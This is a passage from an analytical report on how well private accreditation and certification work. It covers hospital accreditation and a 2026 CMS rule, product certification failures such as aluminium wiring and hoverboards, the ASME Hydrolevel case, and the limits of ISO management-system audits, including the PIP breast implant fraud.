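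This is a serious problem because statistical adjustment compares similar hospitals, and it can do little for a 600-bed teaching hospital when the other group has none like it. Lam and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction, since better-funded hospitals may be more likely to seek accreditation, but nobody knows which bias is larger. A comparison of small hospitals alone would have been more persuasive, and the data included 1,216 accredited hospitals with fewer than 100 beds.

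Baker and Chassin then applied the differences in medical deaths and readmissions to about three million admissions and concluded that patients at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions. But if the two groups are too different to compare, the same comparison cannot show that accreditation saved those lives.

The study's comparison between accreditors is more informative, because hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and by its competitors overlapped far more in size. Their results were almost identical. Among medical patients, 10.1 and 10.3 per cent died, respectively, and among surgical patients, 2.4 per cent died in both groups. Accreditation by the Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor, does not seem to bring a noticeable advantage. The comparison with state-surveyed hospitals also provides little evidence about whether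 inspection itself works, because both groups were inspected. The federal patient-safety site PSNet suggests that private and state surveys may have become so similar that they produce similar results.

Other research is somewhat more favourable. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared how often hospitals gave recommended treatments in 2004 and 2008. Accredited hospitals did slightly better, according to Lam and colleagues' summary, but four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission. The review *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) identified 24 studies of patients' outcomes. Fifteen reported benefits, five found no benefit and none found overall harm. The comparative studies that linked accreditation to lower mortality came only from the Joint Commission's programme and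 a Danish one. Some of them compared hospitals with high and low compliance, so good management may explain both the better compliance and the lower mortality.

A later evaluation, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024), followed hospitals' results over time and found no significant overall improvement. In-hospital deaths may have risen. The researchers considered whether accredited hospitals had started to receive sicker patients, but doubted that this was the full explanation because deaths from heart attacks also rose.

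Overall, the evidence is consistent with accreditation having a modest benefit that is strongest while inspectors are present. It does not support the claim that accreditation is a reliable sign that one hospital is safer than another.

### Late on medical error

Drug mix-ups and operations on the wrong part of the body happened long before the Joint Commission was founded. *To Err Is Human*, a 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine, made them a national issue in the United States. Private inspectors had been visiting hospitals for about eighty years by then and could have noticed these errors earlier.

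GAO cites a federal inspector general's study that found the surveys of that time unlikely to identify patterns of deficient care. In its response, CMS, then called HCFA, said it wanted surveyors to concentrate on medication errors, complications from medical errors, and patient falls (*HCFA on track to beef up oversight of hospitals*). It also wanted more unannounced visits.

In 1999, the Joint Commission began work on "core measures", which track whether hospitals give proven treatments for common life-threatening conditions (*Core measures for developmentally supportive care in neonatal intensive care units*). These measures address care that patients should receive but do not. Rules to prevent accidents followed in the National Patient Safety Goals, which took effect in 2003 and covered matters such as identifying patients correctly and preventing surgery on the wrong site.

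Accreditation was therefore late to address medical error, by decades if we count from the first known harm. It still changed faster than the government's rules. In 1997 CMS proposed revising all of Medicare's hospital conditions, but by 2004 it had finished only some of them.

Incentives help explain the delay. Unlike the early fire insurers, the Joint Commission paid nothing when a patient was harmed, for example by a nurse giving the wrong drug, and its income came from the hospitals it accredited. Errors were also harder to see than fires, because a death from a wrong dose may look like a death from the disease.

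Later research raised doubts about the standards themselves. Sarah Ibrahim and colleagues examined 20 Joint Commission standards that called for specific action and found that the cited references fully supported only six (HealthDay News, 2022). A standard can be sensible without a study behind it, but hospitals spend staff time on every one. The Joint Commission has since removed many hospital requirements that went beyond Medicare's conditions and replaced its safety goals with National Performance Goals. The shorter set took effect in January 2026, and it is too early to know whether the changes have helped or harmed patients.

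### The 2026 rule on conflicts of interest

Accreditors also sell advice, and some offer mock surveys, in which consultants inspect a hospital as the real surveyors would and report what needs fixing. The hospital then pays the same organisation to prepare it for the survey and to conduct the survey. CMS opened an investigation after the Wall Street Journal raised this conflict of interest in September 2017, asked for public comments in 2018 and proposed new rules in 2024.

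CMS published the final rule on 16 June 2026. The rule prohibits accreditors from conducting mock surveys before a facility's initial survey or within 12 months of re-accreditation, according to a press release from CMS (2026). Surveyors may not inspect facilities where they work or have a financial interest. Accreditors must also withdraw accreditation from any facility that Medicare has expelled, according to a memorandum from CMS (2026). These requirements take effect on 16 June 2027, almost ten years after the newspaper article.

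The consulting limits are looser than those for management-system certifiers, who may not sell such advice to their clients. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS tightens oversight of accreditation facilities, limits fee-based consulting* describes the restricted period as the last 12 months of a 36-month accreditation cycle, so accreditors can still sell consulting for much of the cycle. Hospitals will also still choose and pay their accreditors. An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat changed this kind of arrangement for one group of firms.

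The rule also changes how CMS checks accreditors. In 2020, CMS suspended the follow-up inspections used to calculate the disparity rate because of the pandemic, and it has not resumed them. Under the new system, state staff will accompany the accreditor's surveyors and watch them work, according to the AHA, the hospitals' trade association. An accreditor that performs badly must publish a plan to correct its faults.

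Watching a survey as it happens removes the old argument about whether a problem existed when the accreditor visited. But surveyors who know they are being assessed will probably be more careful than usual. GAO made this criticism of the Joint Commission's trial of its new survey process in 2004, when observers accompanied every surveyor. Barnett and colleagues' results suggest that hospital staff, at least, behave differently under observation. CMS may therefore learn more about how well accreditors can inspect than about how well they normally do.

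From 2027, private accreditors will also have to inspect against the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standard, though they may add stricter requirements. In 1965, the government had accepted a private body's rules in place of its own inspection.

### Guidance and a certificate for hospital AI

In June 2025 the Joint Commission announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit that clinicians founded to promote responsible use of AI in health care. The partners planned to spread good practice to more than 80 per cent of American healthcare organisations and programmes (Joint Commission, 2025). Their first guidance, issued on 17 September 2025, recommended that hospitals adopt AI policies, validate tools locally and monitor them in use (ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*). Local validation matters because a tool that works well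 on one hospital's patients may do worse on another's.

The guidance also covers privacy, data security, bias and the reporting of safety events, but it is not binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). On 1 June 2026 the Joint Commission turned it into a voluntary certification, which is also open to hospitals it does not accredit (MedWrench, *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*). The Joint Commission reported that more than 80 per cent of physicians were already using AI at work (Joint Commission (2026)). It therefore acted after most doctors had adopted the technology, though much sooner than it had on medical error.

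In July 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), the largest health system in New Jersey, became the first health system to earn the certificate. It reports that the Joint Commission reviewed its governance, privacy safeguards, staff training, information for patients, and processes for reducing bias and monitoring whether AI tools work safely.

The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) explains that the certification does not evaluate individual AI products or determine which uses are appropriate. Suppose a certified hospital uses software that warns doctors about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the software misses many cases. The Joint Commission's reviewers would see that the hospital has a process for monitoring the software, but the hospital would be responsible for finding the missed cases.

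## Certified products and the hazards their tests missed, 1965 to 2026

Product certifiers examine the product itself, unlike the reviewers behind the Joint Commission's AI certificate. But certifiers test samples under conditions they choose in advance, and some products have passed and then caught fire in ordinary use, including foam insulation and aluminium house wiring in the 1960s and 1970s. Hoverboards and electric bicycles later caused fires for other reasons.

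### Foam plastics and the small flame

In the 1960s, builders began to insulate walls and roofs with polyurethane and polystyrene foam. Manufacturers advertised many of these foams as "self-extinguishing" or "non-burning", relying mainly on two tests that ASTM published.

The smaller test, ASTM D1692, used a strip of foam six inches long. A technician laid it flat on a wire support and held a gas flame to one end for a minute. If the foam stopped burning before the flame reached a line five inches along, the manufacturer could call it self-extinguishing. The larger test, ASTM E84, came from UL and uses a sample about 24 feet long on the ceiling of a narrow tunnel. Gas burners heat one end for ten minutes while a technician tracks the flame. The flame-spread score is 0 for cement board and about 100 for red oak. Some foams scored 25 or less, which put them in the best class.

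A strip of foam burning on a laboratory bench loses most of its heat to the cool surroundings. In a room lined with the same foam, hot gases collect under the ceiling, and the walls and ceiling heat one another. Radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so a surface at 627°C (900 kelvin) gives off 81 times as much as at 27°C (300 kelvin). This heat drives flammable vapour out of foam that has not yet caught fire. Because foam insulates so well, little heat escapes into the wall behind it, and its surface warms very quickly. Flame retardants that stop a small flame can fail under heating this strong. The tunnel test used far more material, but some foams melted and dropped from the ceiling, away from the flame.

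A fire at the Club Cinq-Sept, a French dance hall with polyurethane decor, killed 146 people on 1 November 1970. Locked exits contributed to the deaths. The fire showed how fast a foam-lined room could burn, but it is not evidence about American labels.

In 1973 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a complaint against foam manufacturers, their trade association and ASTM, arguing that the tests did not predict how foam would behave in a real fire, so the labels misled buyers. Materials Engineering's *FTC Says Plastics Are a Serious Fire Hazard* (1973) reported the agency's warning that summer. The industry settled the following year, and the settlement called for a hazard alert to users, according to Building Official and Code Administrator's *Plastics Industry Makes Peace With FTC* (1974). Manufacturers also agreed to pay $5 million for fire research. The FTC was considering wider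 rules on how sellers described plastics, but it postponed a hearing on them, according to its *Disclosure Requirements and Prohibitions Concerning the Flammability of Plastics* (1975).

From the mid-1970s, American model building codes required a covering, typically half-inch plasterboard, between most foam and the room. This was sensible because the covering protected people even if nobody could predict exactly how the foam would burn. ASTM later withdrew the small test.

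The tunnel test remained in use. UMTA, the federal agency for urban transport, considered a request to add the disclaimer that an FTC consent order required for flame-spread ratings, but decided that the disclaimer did not affect its use of the test. Laboratories also developed tests closer to conditions in a real room. Rose's *Fire Codes and Foam Plastics* describes one in which a stack of wood burns in a corner built from three panels, so the panels can heat one another. Hoff (2013) points out that the tests for commercial buildings tend to be much more rigorous than the tunnel test.

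### Aluminium wiring and the loose screw

UL began labelling aluminium conductors in 1946 and in 1957 accepted the type of cable common in houses (Bunten, Donaldson and McDowell, 1974, *Hazard Assessment of Aluminum Electrical Wiring in Residential Use*). Builders used little aluminium cable until copper became scarce and expensive in the mid-1960s. The industry produced about 23 million metres of it in house-wiring sizes from 1960 to 1965 and about 737 million from 1966 to 1971.

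The price of copper also led manufacturers of outlets and switches to replace brass screws with plated steel. Based on an earlier investigation, UL had judged most ordinary outlets suitable for either copper or aluminium wire, and in 1966 it began to approve outlets specifically for both. Battelle, a research institute, later found that zinc-plated steel screws and aluminium wire were incompatible. The wire, the outlet and the screw had all changed within a few years, and the danger was at the connection between them.

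*Aluminum Branch Circuit Wiring in Residences* (National Bureau of Standards, 1975) summarises public hearings held in 1974. At the hearings, UL's Baron Whitaker described the original testing in 1965, which aluminium wire passed at a 150 per cent overload. UL's original requirements called for screws tightened to a torque (turning force) of 20 inch-pounds, but few electricians measured torque. The chief electrical inspector of Huntington Beach, California, testified that he had never seen a torque screwdriver.

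Engineers at Kaiser Aluminum found that connections tightened to 12 to 15 inch-pounds stayed tight through repeated heating and cooling, while poorly made ones at 4 to 6 inch-pounds tended to loosen. Installing an outlet could loosen a weak connection further. Staff at the National Bureau of Standards, the federal measurement laboratory, tightened 24 connections on older outlets to 6 inch-pounds and then pushed the outlets into wall boxes. One connection came completely loose, and another 11 kept less than half of their original tightness.

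Aluminium expands more than copper when it warms, slowly yields under pressure, and forms a hard oxide that blocks current. The bureau's chief research engineer, Jacob Rabinow, favoured a seasonal explanation. In summer, an air conditioner's current heats the connection and the squeezed wire gradually gives way. When the load stops and the weather cools, the wire shrinks and may no longer press against the metal. Oxide then forms in the gap, resistance rises, and the connection overheats the next time it carries a heavy current.

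William Abbott of Battelle disagreed. He found no correlation between this yielding and failure, and blamed tiny movements that wore the surfaces and built up oxide. Kaiser also thought movement was the main cause. But the specialists agreed that a weak connection could deteriorate over time, so a short test on a tight connection was poor evidence of how connections would perform in a house.

Loose steel screws were also dangerous. The bureau passed 15 amperes, a normal household current, through a loose connection and disturbed the wire slightly. With steel screws, the joint began to glow and a nearby part of the outlet reached about 400°C, whether the wire was copper or aluminium. With brass screws, the same part stayed at about 45°C. Aluminium was therefore only part of the problem, although it made connections more likely to loosen.

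#### How dangerous was it?

UL had begun receiving reports of trouble with aluminium wiring by 1968. In Prince George's County, Maryland, the chief electrical inspector counted about 100 failures that caused structural damage among some 45,000 homes with the wiring. These failures came between eight days and eight years after the first residents moved in. Whitaker told the hearings that tests showed failures usually came within a few months, but the Maryland record suggests this was too optimistic.

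Whitaker also cited a survey of inspectors that attributed an average of 40 fires a year to aluminium connections from 1962 to 1972, against about 660,000 residential fires of all kinds. This comparison was not very reassuring because the average included years before 1966, when builders used little aluminium and very few houses could have had such a fire.

Some local figures looked far worse for aluminium wiring. The fire department in Fountain Valley, California, had answered 27 calls about household circuits in three years, 26 of them involving aluminium, although it estimated that more than 80 per cent of homes had copper. But Bunten and colleagues warned that an inspector who distrusted aluminium might blame it whenever it was present at a fire. They also rejected a widely quoted claim that aluminium failed seven times as often as copper. The claim came from a survey by UL and an electrical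 manufacturers' association, and only 13.5 per cent of the inspectors and contractors surveyed had answered. Fairfax County, Virginia, reported no more trouble with aluminium than with copper, and its inspector credited strict workmanship rules and more frequent inspections.

Better evidence came from a later survey for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which began work in 1973. The survey found that homes built before 1972 with aluminium wiring were 55 times as likely as copper-wired homes to have an outlet connection in "Fire Hazard Conditions". CPSC's *Repairing Aluminum Wiring* (2011) defines this as cover-plate screws reaching 149°C, sparks from the outlet, or charring around it. The figure is for hazardous outlet connections, not house fires, and the survey did not cover other connections or homes built after 1972. It is still strong evidence that approved products became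 dangerous in use.

In April 1974, a fire in Hampton Bays, New York, killed two people. Officials traced it to an overheated aluminium connection. The CPSC received reports of fires that killed a total of 12 people, according to *Kaiser Aluminum & Chemical Corp. v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*.

#### UL's corrections and the federal case

UL revised its specifications for aluminium wire in September 1970. A year later it withdrew the old marking for outlets unless they passed a new test. It listed the first outlet under that programme, labelled CO/ALR, in June 1972. UL now tested loosely tightened connections and added bending and vibration tests. By January 1971, at least ten jurisdictions in Orange County, California, had already banned connecting aluminium wire directly to ordinary household outlets and switches.

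The new outlets were a clear improvement. After UL had put two of them through more than 4,000 heating cycles each, the bureau found hardly any increase in their resistance. But CPSC later reported that CO/ALR devices had failed in laboratory tests with the kind of wire already installed in homes, even under realistic conditions, and it considers them an incomplete repair at best.

Federal action was slower. The CPSC invited outsiders to propose a standard that could become mandatory, and began formal rulemaking in November 1975. In October 1977 it sued 26 manufacturers, asking the court to order warnings and repairs in as many as two million homes. The case stalled over whether a house's wiring was a "consumer product". The CPSC could investigate a component, but the alleged hazard came from the system as a whole. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. Anaconda Company* (1979), the D.C.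 Circuit doubted that consumers customarily bought whole wiring systems separately from houses, and returned the question to the lower court.

### A competitor on the boiler committee

Standards can also do harm when the people who interpret them have something to gain, as in *ASME v. Hydrolevel*, the 1982 US Supreme Court antitrust case over ASME's boiler code.

Hydrolevel sold a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. The device included a short delay so that normal movement of the water would not keep switching the boiler off. In 1971 Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code.

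James and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T.R. Hardin, and planned a letter asking ASME whether a cut-off with a delay complied with the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, who had helped draft it. He also wrote the reply, warning that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. ASME sent it on its letterhead with a staff member's signature. McDonnell & Miller's salespeople then used it to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

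The code did not prohibit delays, and a device with a delay could still act in time if its sensor sat high enough in the boiler. But the warning was effective because it sounded reasonable. Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

The Supreme Court held ASME liable by six votes to three, although ASME had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it. Customers trusted the reply because it appeared to come from ASME, and the majority reasoned that liability would encourage ASME to supervise its volunteers. Hardin helped one manufacturer against another even though he was an executive of Hartford Steam Boiler, an insurer with an interest in preventing explosions.

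### Hoverboards: a standard within months

Hoverboards, the two-wheeled boards that riders steer by leaning, became a popular gift in late 2015, and some caught fire while charging or in use. The CPSC counted 52 fires in 24 states between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016. The fires caused more than $2 million in damage and destroyed two homes.

No safety standard covered the whole board. When Amazon asked its sellers for proof of safety that December, it cited separate standards for batteries and chargers. A battery cell could pass its own test and still overheat inside a board whose electronics let it overcharge. Some manufacturers may have skipped even these tests, so the gap in the standards may not explain every fire.

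UL began certifying hoverboards under a new standard, UL 2272, on 2 February 2016, a few months after the first widely reported fires. Its engineers tested each board's electrical system as a unit by overcharging, short-circuiting, vibrating and dropping it, and by exposing it to water. Two weeks later the CPSC told manufacturers, importers and retailers that boards that did not meet the standard posed an unreasonable fire risk, and threatened seizures and recalls. In July ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards after at least 99 reports of batteries overheating, smoking or catching fire.

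UL deserves credit for acting quickly on hoverboards in 2016. It published usable requirements before the formal edition came out in November, when it could have spent a year on committee work while families kept charging untested boards. With aluminium wiring, UL took four years to get from the first reports to a new kind of outlet. Hoverboards were an easier task because engineers already understood how lithium-ion batteries fail and the fires followed soon after purchase.

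The standard could not make the hoverboards already in people's homes safe. Hoverboard fires in Pennsylvania killed two girls in Harrisburg in March 2017 and two sisters in Hellertown in April 2022. After the Hellertown fire, the manufacturer, Jetson, recalled about 53,000 boards.

### Electric bicycles: a standard few had to follow

UL published UL 2849, its standard for the electrical systems of electric bicycles, in January 2020. Under the standard, engineers test the battery, charger and motor together, as they do for hoverboards. The standard existed before most of the deaths in New York City, where delivery workers often charged their bicycles overnight in apartments and shops. But sellers did not have to meet it, and uncertified bicycles and replacement batteries were cheaper.

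In December 2022 the CPSC urged more than 2,000 companies to comply with UL's standards. It had received reports of at least 208 fires or overheating incidents involving electric bicycles, scooters and hoverboards since the start of 2021, with at least 19 deaths.

New York City made certification compulsory through Local Law 39, which took effect on 16 September 2023. The law covers the sale, lease and rental of electric bicycles, other powered mobility devices such as scooters, and their batteries. The city's fire department recorded the following totals for lithium-ion battery fires, which include some other products:

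| Year | Fires | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 104 | 4 |
| 2022 | About 220 | 6 |
| 2023 | 268 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 6 |

Deaths fell by two-thirds in the law's first full year, but fires rose slightly, which makes it hard to credit certification with most of the improvement. If safer bicycles had quickly replaced dangerous ones, fires should have fallen too, unless the number of bicycles grew enough to offset the effect. The totals are not adjusted for the number of bicycles in use and do not separate certified models from uncertified ones.

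Chance probably played a part, since a few bad fires could change the annual death toll considerably. One fire at a bicycle shop in Chinatown killed four people in June 2023. The city also ran safety campaigns and inspected shops more closely, and some riders may have moved their batteries out of apartments. Outdoor fires are still included in the fire count but are much less likely to kill people in their sleep.

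The law may show more benefit later, because it controls new sales while owners can keep using their old bicycles, as householders kept their old wiring. Certification is also little evidence of a bicycle's safety after its owner fits a cheap replacement battery or plugs in the wrong charger. In the same year, New York banned the sale of lithium-ion batteries rebuilt from used cells, which should reduce one of these risks if inspectors enforce the ban.

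### Which failures had which cause

| Case | Main gap | Early reports of harm | Private correction | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foam plastics | Heat from surrounding walls and ceiling | By 1970 | Settlement in 1974 | Building codes from the mid-1970s |
| Aluminium wiring | Loose screws and years of use | By 1968 | 1970 to 1972 | Local bans by January 1971 |
| Hoverboards | No test of the whole board | 2015 | February 2016 | New York City in 2023 |
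| Electric bicycles | Certification was optional | By 2019 | January 2020 | New York City in 2023 |

Foam plastics and aluminium wiring are the clearest cases of tests that did not represent real use. Manufacturers of both profited from the approvals, and foam manufacturers had an obvious interest in terms like "self-extinguishing". But critics at the wiring hearings accused UL of inadequate testing, not of selling its approval, and an honest laboratory using the same tight screws would also have missed the fault. A conflict of interest clearly decided the outcome only in Hydrolevel.

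Hoverboards lacked a suitable standard, at least for the first few months. Electric bicycles had one from 2020, but no rule made sellers use it. UL could write the missing hoverboard standard itself, but New York needed legislation to make sellers use the one for electric bicycles.

Better laboratory tests might have caught the wiring problem before 1966, but UL could also have retested used goods, as it had before the First World War. When the National Bureau of Standards examined six used outlets from the burned house in Hampton Bays, it found 12 of their 24 screw connections loose. If UL had collected outlets from ordinary homes in 1967, it would probably have found loose screws too, before most of the aluminium cable was sold.

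## Management system certificates: measured effects and certified sites that failed, 1987 to 2019

ISO 9001, published in 1987, made it possible to certify a manufacturer without testing its products. It drew on a British standard from 1979 and on the quality rules that armed forces wrote for their suppliers. Large customers often sent their own inspectors to each supplier, so a busy factory might receive many overlapping visits. A certificate that every customer accepted could replace most of those visits.

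The first edition required a manufacturer to write down how it reviewed contracts, controlled designs, bought materials, calibrated instruments and dealt with faulty goods, and then to follow those procedures. It set no limit on the number of faulty goods. A company also has to establish what its customers need and check that its products provide it, but the auditor need not test the products. The certificate is therefore mainly evidence that the company follows its own procedures consistently.

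ISO 14001 applied this approach to environmental management in 1996, and OHSAS 18001 applied it to health and safety at work in 1999. ISO 45001 replaced OHSAS 18001 in 2018. To earn an ISO 14001 certificate, a site reviews its environmental practices, adopts a plan, assigns responsibilities and prepares to correct problems, as Potoski and Prakash explain in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*. The Pacific Institute, an American research group, noted that the standard does not limit the pollutants a site may discharge. A site with a poor record of obeying environmental law can still be certified if it sets up the required system.

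Because these standards prescribe so little about the work itself, a bank and a steelworks can both use them. But two sites with the same certificate may therefore differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

### The three-year cycle

The general rules for these audits come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which NABCB reproduces at length in its assessment form. The client proposes which activities and sites the certificate should cover. The certification body then draws up a three-year audit programme.

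The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready for stage 2. They point out any problems that could count against the client in stage 2, and the client has time to fix them. In stage 2, the auditors check whether staff follow the procedures by interviewing them, watching them work and reading records. The certification body agrees the dates with the client in advance and names the auditors early enough for the client to object to any of them. A guide, often one of the client's employees, normally accompanies each auditor.

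People who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The certification body must then audit the client again within 12 months, and at least once each calendar year after that, until the renewal audit in the third year. These surveillance audits need not cover the whole system, but they always include the client's internal audits, complaint handling, any major changes, and its response to earlier findings. The certification body may also visit unannounced, for example to investigate a complaint, but the ordinary cycle does not require unannounced visits.

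Suppose a chemical plant's procedure requires a yearly check of every pressure gauge, and an auditor finds one that nobody has checked for eighteen months. The auditor records a nonconformity, naming the requirement and describing the evidence, but may not suggest the cause or the remedy. The plant must check the gauge and find out why its staff overlooked it. Perhaps the reminder system drops any gauge that someone moves to another pipe, so other gauges may be overdue too.

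If the nonconformity is minor, the plant can receive its certificate once the certification body accepts its plan to deal with the problem. A major nonconformity, one that puts the working of the whole system in doubt, delays the certificate until the certification body has verified the correction. If this takes more than six months after stage 2, the auditors must repeat stage 2. A certified client that persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements faces suspension, usually for no more than six months. If it does not solve the problem, it then loses the certificate or part of its scope.

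Under the rules, a certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit". Auditors judge whether the management system can keep the client within the law, not whether the client has broken it. If they see signs of an immediate and serious danger, they must report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. The certification body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client consents or a law or contract requires disclosure. Workers and neighbours may therefore never hear about a danger that an auditor has noticed.

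### What a sample can miss

At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell the client that they saw only a sample of the evidence and that their conclusions are therefore uncertain. The uncertainty can be large. If 2 per cent of a company's maintenance records show a fault and the auditor reads 20 records chosen at random, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.98 to the power 20, or about 67 per cent. If the auditor reads 150 records, the chance of missing the problem falls to about 5 per cent.

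Repeated visits make an auditor more likely to find a fault. If 2 per cent of records show a fault, and the auditor reads 20 new records at the main audit and at each of two surveillance audits, the chance of seeing no fault at any of them is 0.98 to the power 60, or about 30 per cent. But by the last visit the fault may have gone unnoticed for two years. Auditors can miss rarer faults even in much bigger samples. If one record in 1,000 shows a fault, an auditor who reads 150 will miss it about 86 per cent of the time.

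These figures assume a random choice. An experienced auditor may do better by concentrating on the night shift, new employees or a machine with a history of trouble, while an auditor who accepts whatever files the client brings to the meeting room will probably do worse.

Checking more records will not reveal a hazard that nobody recorded. If nobody writes down that a fire door is locked, 150 inspection sheets are as useless as 20 for discovering it. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem of forged records either, because they look clean. To find these problems, the auditor has to try the door, test the product, or compare the records with others that are harder to forge.

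### Measured effects on injuries and pollution

Management certificates can still be useful despite these limits, because preparing for an audit may lead a company to repair machines or train people, even if the auditor would never have found the problems. Several researchers have tested this by comparing certified sites with uncertified ones. Their main difficulty is that companies choose whether to seek a certificate, and well-run companies may be more likely to do so.

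The most persuasive study of injuries is *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The study links private OHSAS 18001 certification records from some of the world's largest certification bodies, covering 1995 to 2016, to injury data that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from individual workplaces.

The researchers matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about equally likely to seek a certificate, then compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification reduced all recorded injuries and illnesses by 20 per cent, and cases in which a worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24 per cent. These reductions are relative to the uncertified workplaces, which may also have improved. For example, if a certified factory and its match both began with ten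 injuries a year and the uncertified one improved to 7.5, a 20 per cent effect would mean that the certified one improved to 6.

Workplaces that sought the certificate also had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable workplaces before they were certified. A customer choosing a supplier can still treat the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace, on average, whether or not certification made it safer. But a government that wants to reduce injuries by making certification compulsory cannot assume that the same difference would follow, because compulsion would bring in workplaces that had not sought the certificate.

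Matching deals with only part of this problem. A new manager who cares about safety might buy better machinery and apply for a certificate in the same year, and the fall in injuries could then be due to the machinery rather than the certificate. Another problem is that the injury counts come from employers. Certification may lead some of them to record injuries more carefully, which would hide part of the benefit, and others to leave injuries out to make their figures look good. Even so, a reduction of a fifth is good evidence that this kind of certificate can reduce injuries.

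The evidence on injuries is weaker for ISO 9001, as one might expect of a quality standard. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared certified companies in California with similar uncertified ones, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The certified companies were far less likely to go out of business. Among those that survived, injury rates fell slightly after certification, but the total cost of injuries did not, perhaps because the injuries avoided were mostly minor. The closures also complicate the comparison. If the worst-run uncertified companies closed, comparing only the survivors would have made the certified group look less impressive than it was.

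Potoski and Prakash studied nearly 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. They found that facilities certified to ISO 14001 spent less time in breach of government rules than they would have without the certificate, after allowing for their earlier records and their choice to join. A companion paper from the same year, *Covenants with weak swords*, examined more than 3,000 facilities and found that the certified ones reduced their emissions more than the others did.

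Potoski and Prakash suggest two explanations. Some facilities break the law because they don't know what it requires, and setting up an environmental management system makes them find out. Others break it deliberately, and an outside auditor makes that harder to hide. Potoski and Prakash admit that they have no direct evidence for either explanation. The second is plausible partly because government inspections were so rare. Between 1996 and 1998, inspectors checked fewer than 1 per cent of 122,226 large facilities for air, water and land pollution together. Setting up the system and having it audited also cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, enough to discourage a company that wanted only a logo.

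Other researchers have found no effect. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four such studies, published between 2005 and 2015, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*. They suggest that some heavy polluters may seek the certificate to reduce public pressure and government inspections. If so, the effect of ISO 14001 would depend on which facilities get certified, and an average across all of them would hide this.

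The evidence for OHSAS 18001 is therefore stronger than the evidence for ISO 14001, though in both cases it comes from companies that volunteered for certification. One possible reason is that ordinary injuries happen often and managers can count them. A factory with thirty cut hands a year can soon see whether a new machine guard works, but it gets no such feedback on its precautions against a disaster that has never happened.

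### Four certified sites

Inspectors had approved each of the following sites before people came to harm, but they had inspected very different things.

| Site | Certifier and date | What the inspectors judged | Toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poly Implant Prothèse, France | TÜV Rheinland, from 1997 | The quality system and the product's design | Thousands of women with faulty breast implants |
| Ali Enterprises, Pakistan | RINA, August 2012 | Working conditions in a clothing factory | More than 250 deaths |
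| Jensen Farms, United States | A subcontractor of PrimusLabs, July 2011 | Hygiene in a melon packing shed | 33 deaths |
| Brumadinho, Brazil | TÜV SÜD, June and September 2018 | The stability of a dam | 270 deaths |

Only the Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) case was mainly a failure of management system auditing. The factory's certificate covered working conditions and some management requirements. The melon audit was a scored hygiene inspection, and engineers approved the dam from calculations.

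### PIP and the missing gel

For years, PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had approval to use. European law required a private certifier (a "notified body") to approve the implants before they could go on sale, and PIP appointed the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland's work included auditing PIP's quality system, examining the implants' design and carrying out later surveillance, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

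TÜV Rheinland's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They did not inspect its business records or have the implants examined. PIP could therefore show them a satisfactory production process and use different silicone after they left. Doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in 2010 the French authorities discovered that PIP had switched the silicone.

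The evidence of PIP's fraud was in its purchase and production records, which the auditors did not compare. For example, a manufacturer needs 3,000 kilograms of approved gel to make 10,000 implants containing 300 grams each, so an auditor who finds invoices for only 1,000 kilograms has good reason to ask about the rest. In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence held that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between PIP's gel purchases and its output, as DW reported in *PIP breast implants* (2021). Sampling more of the quality records would not have helped without this comparison.

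Courts took years to decide whether the auditors should have inspected more closely. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, later had them removed, and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. A German appeals court ruled that regular, announced inspections were enough unless something suggested improper practices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*.

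The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, then considered the case. Its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This rule is poorly suited to detecting fraud, because a certifier that never checks a manufacturer's purchases may never receive the evidence that would oblige it to do so.

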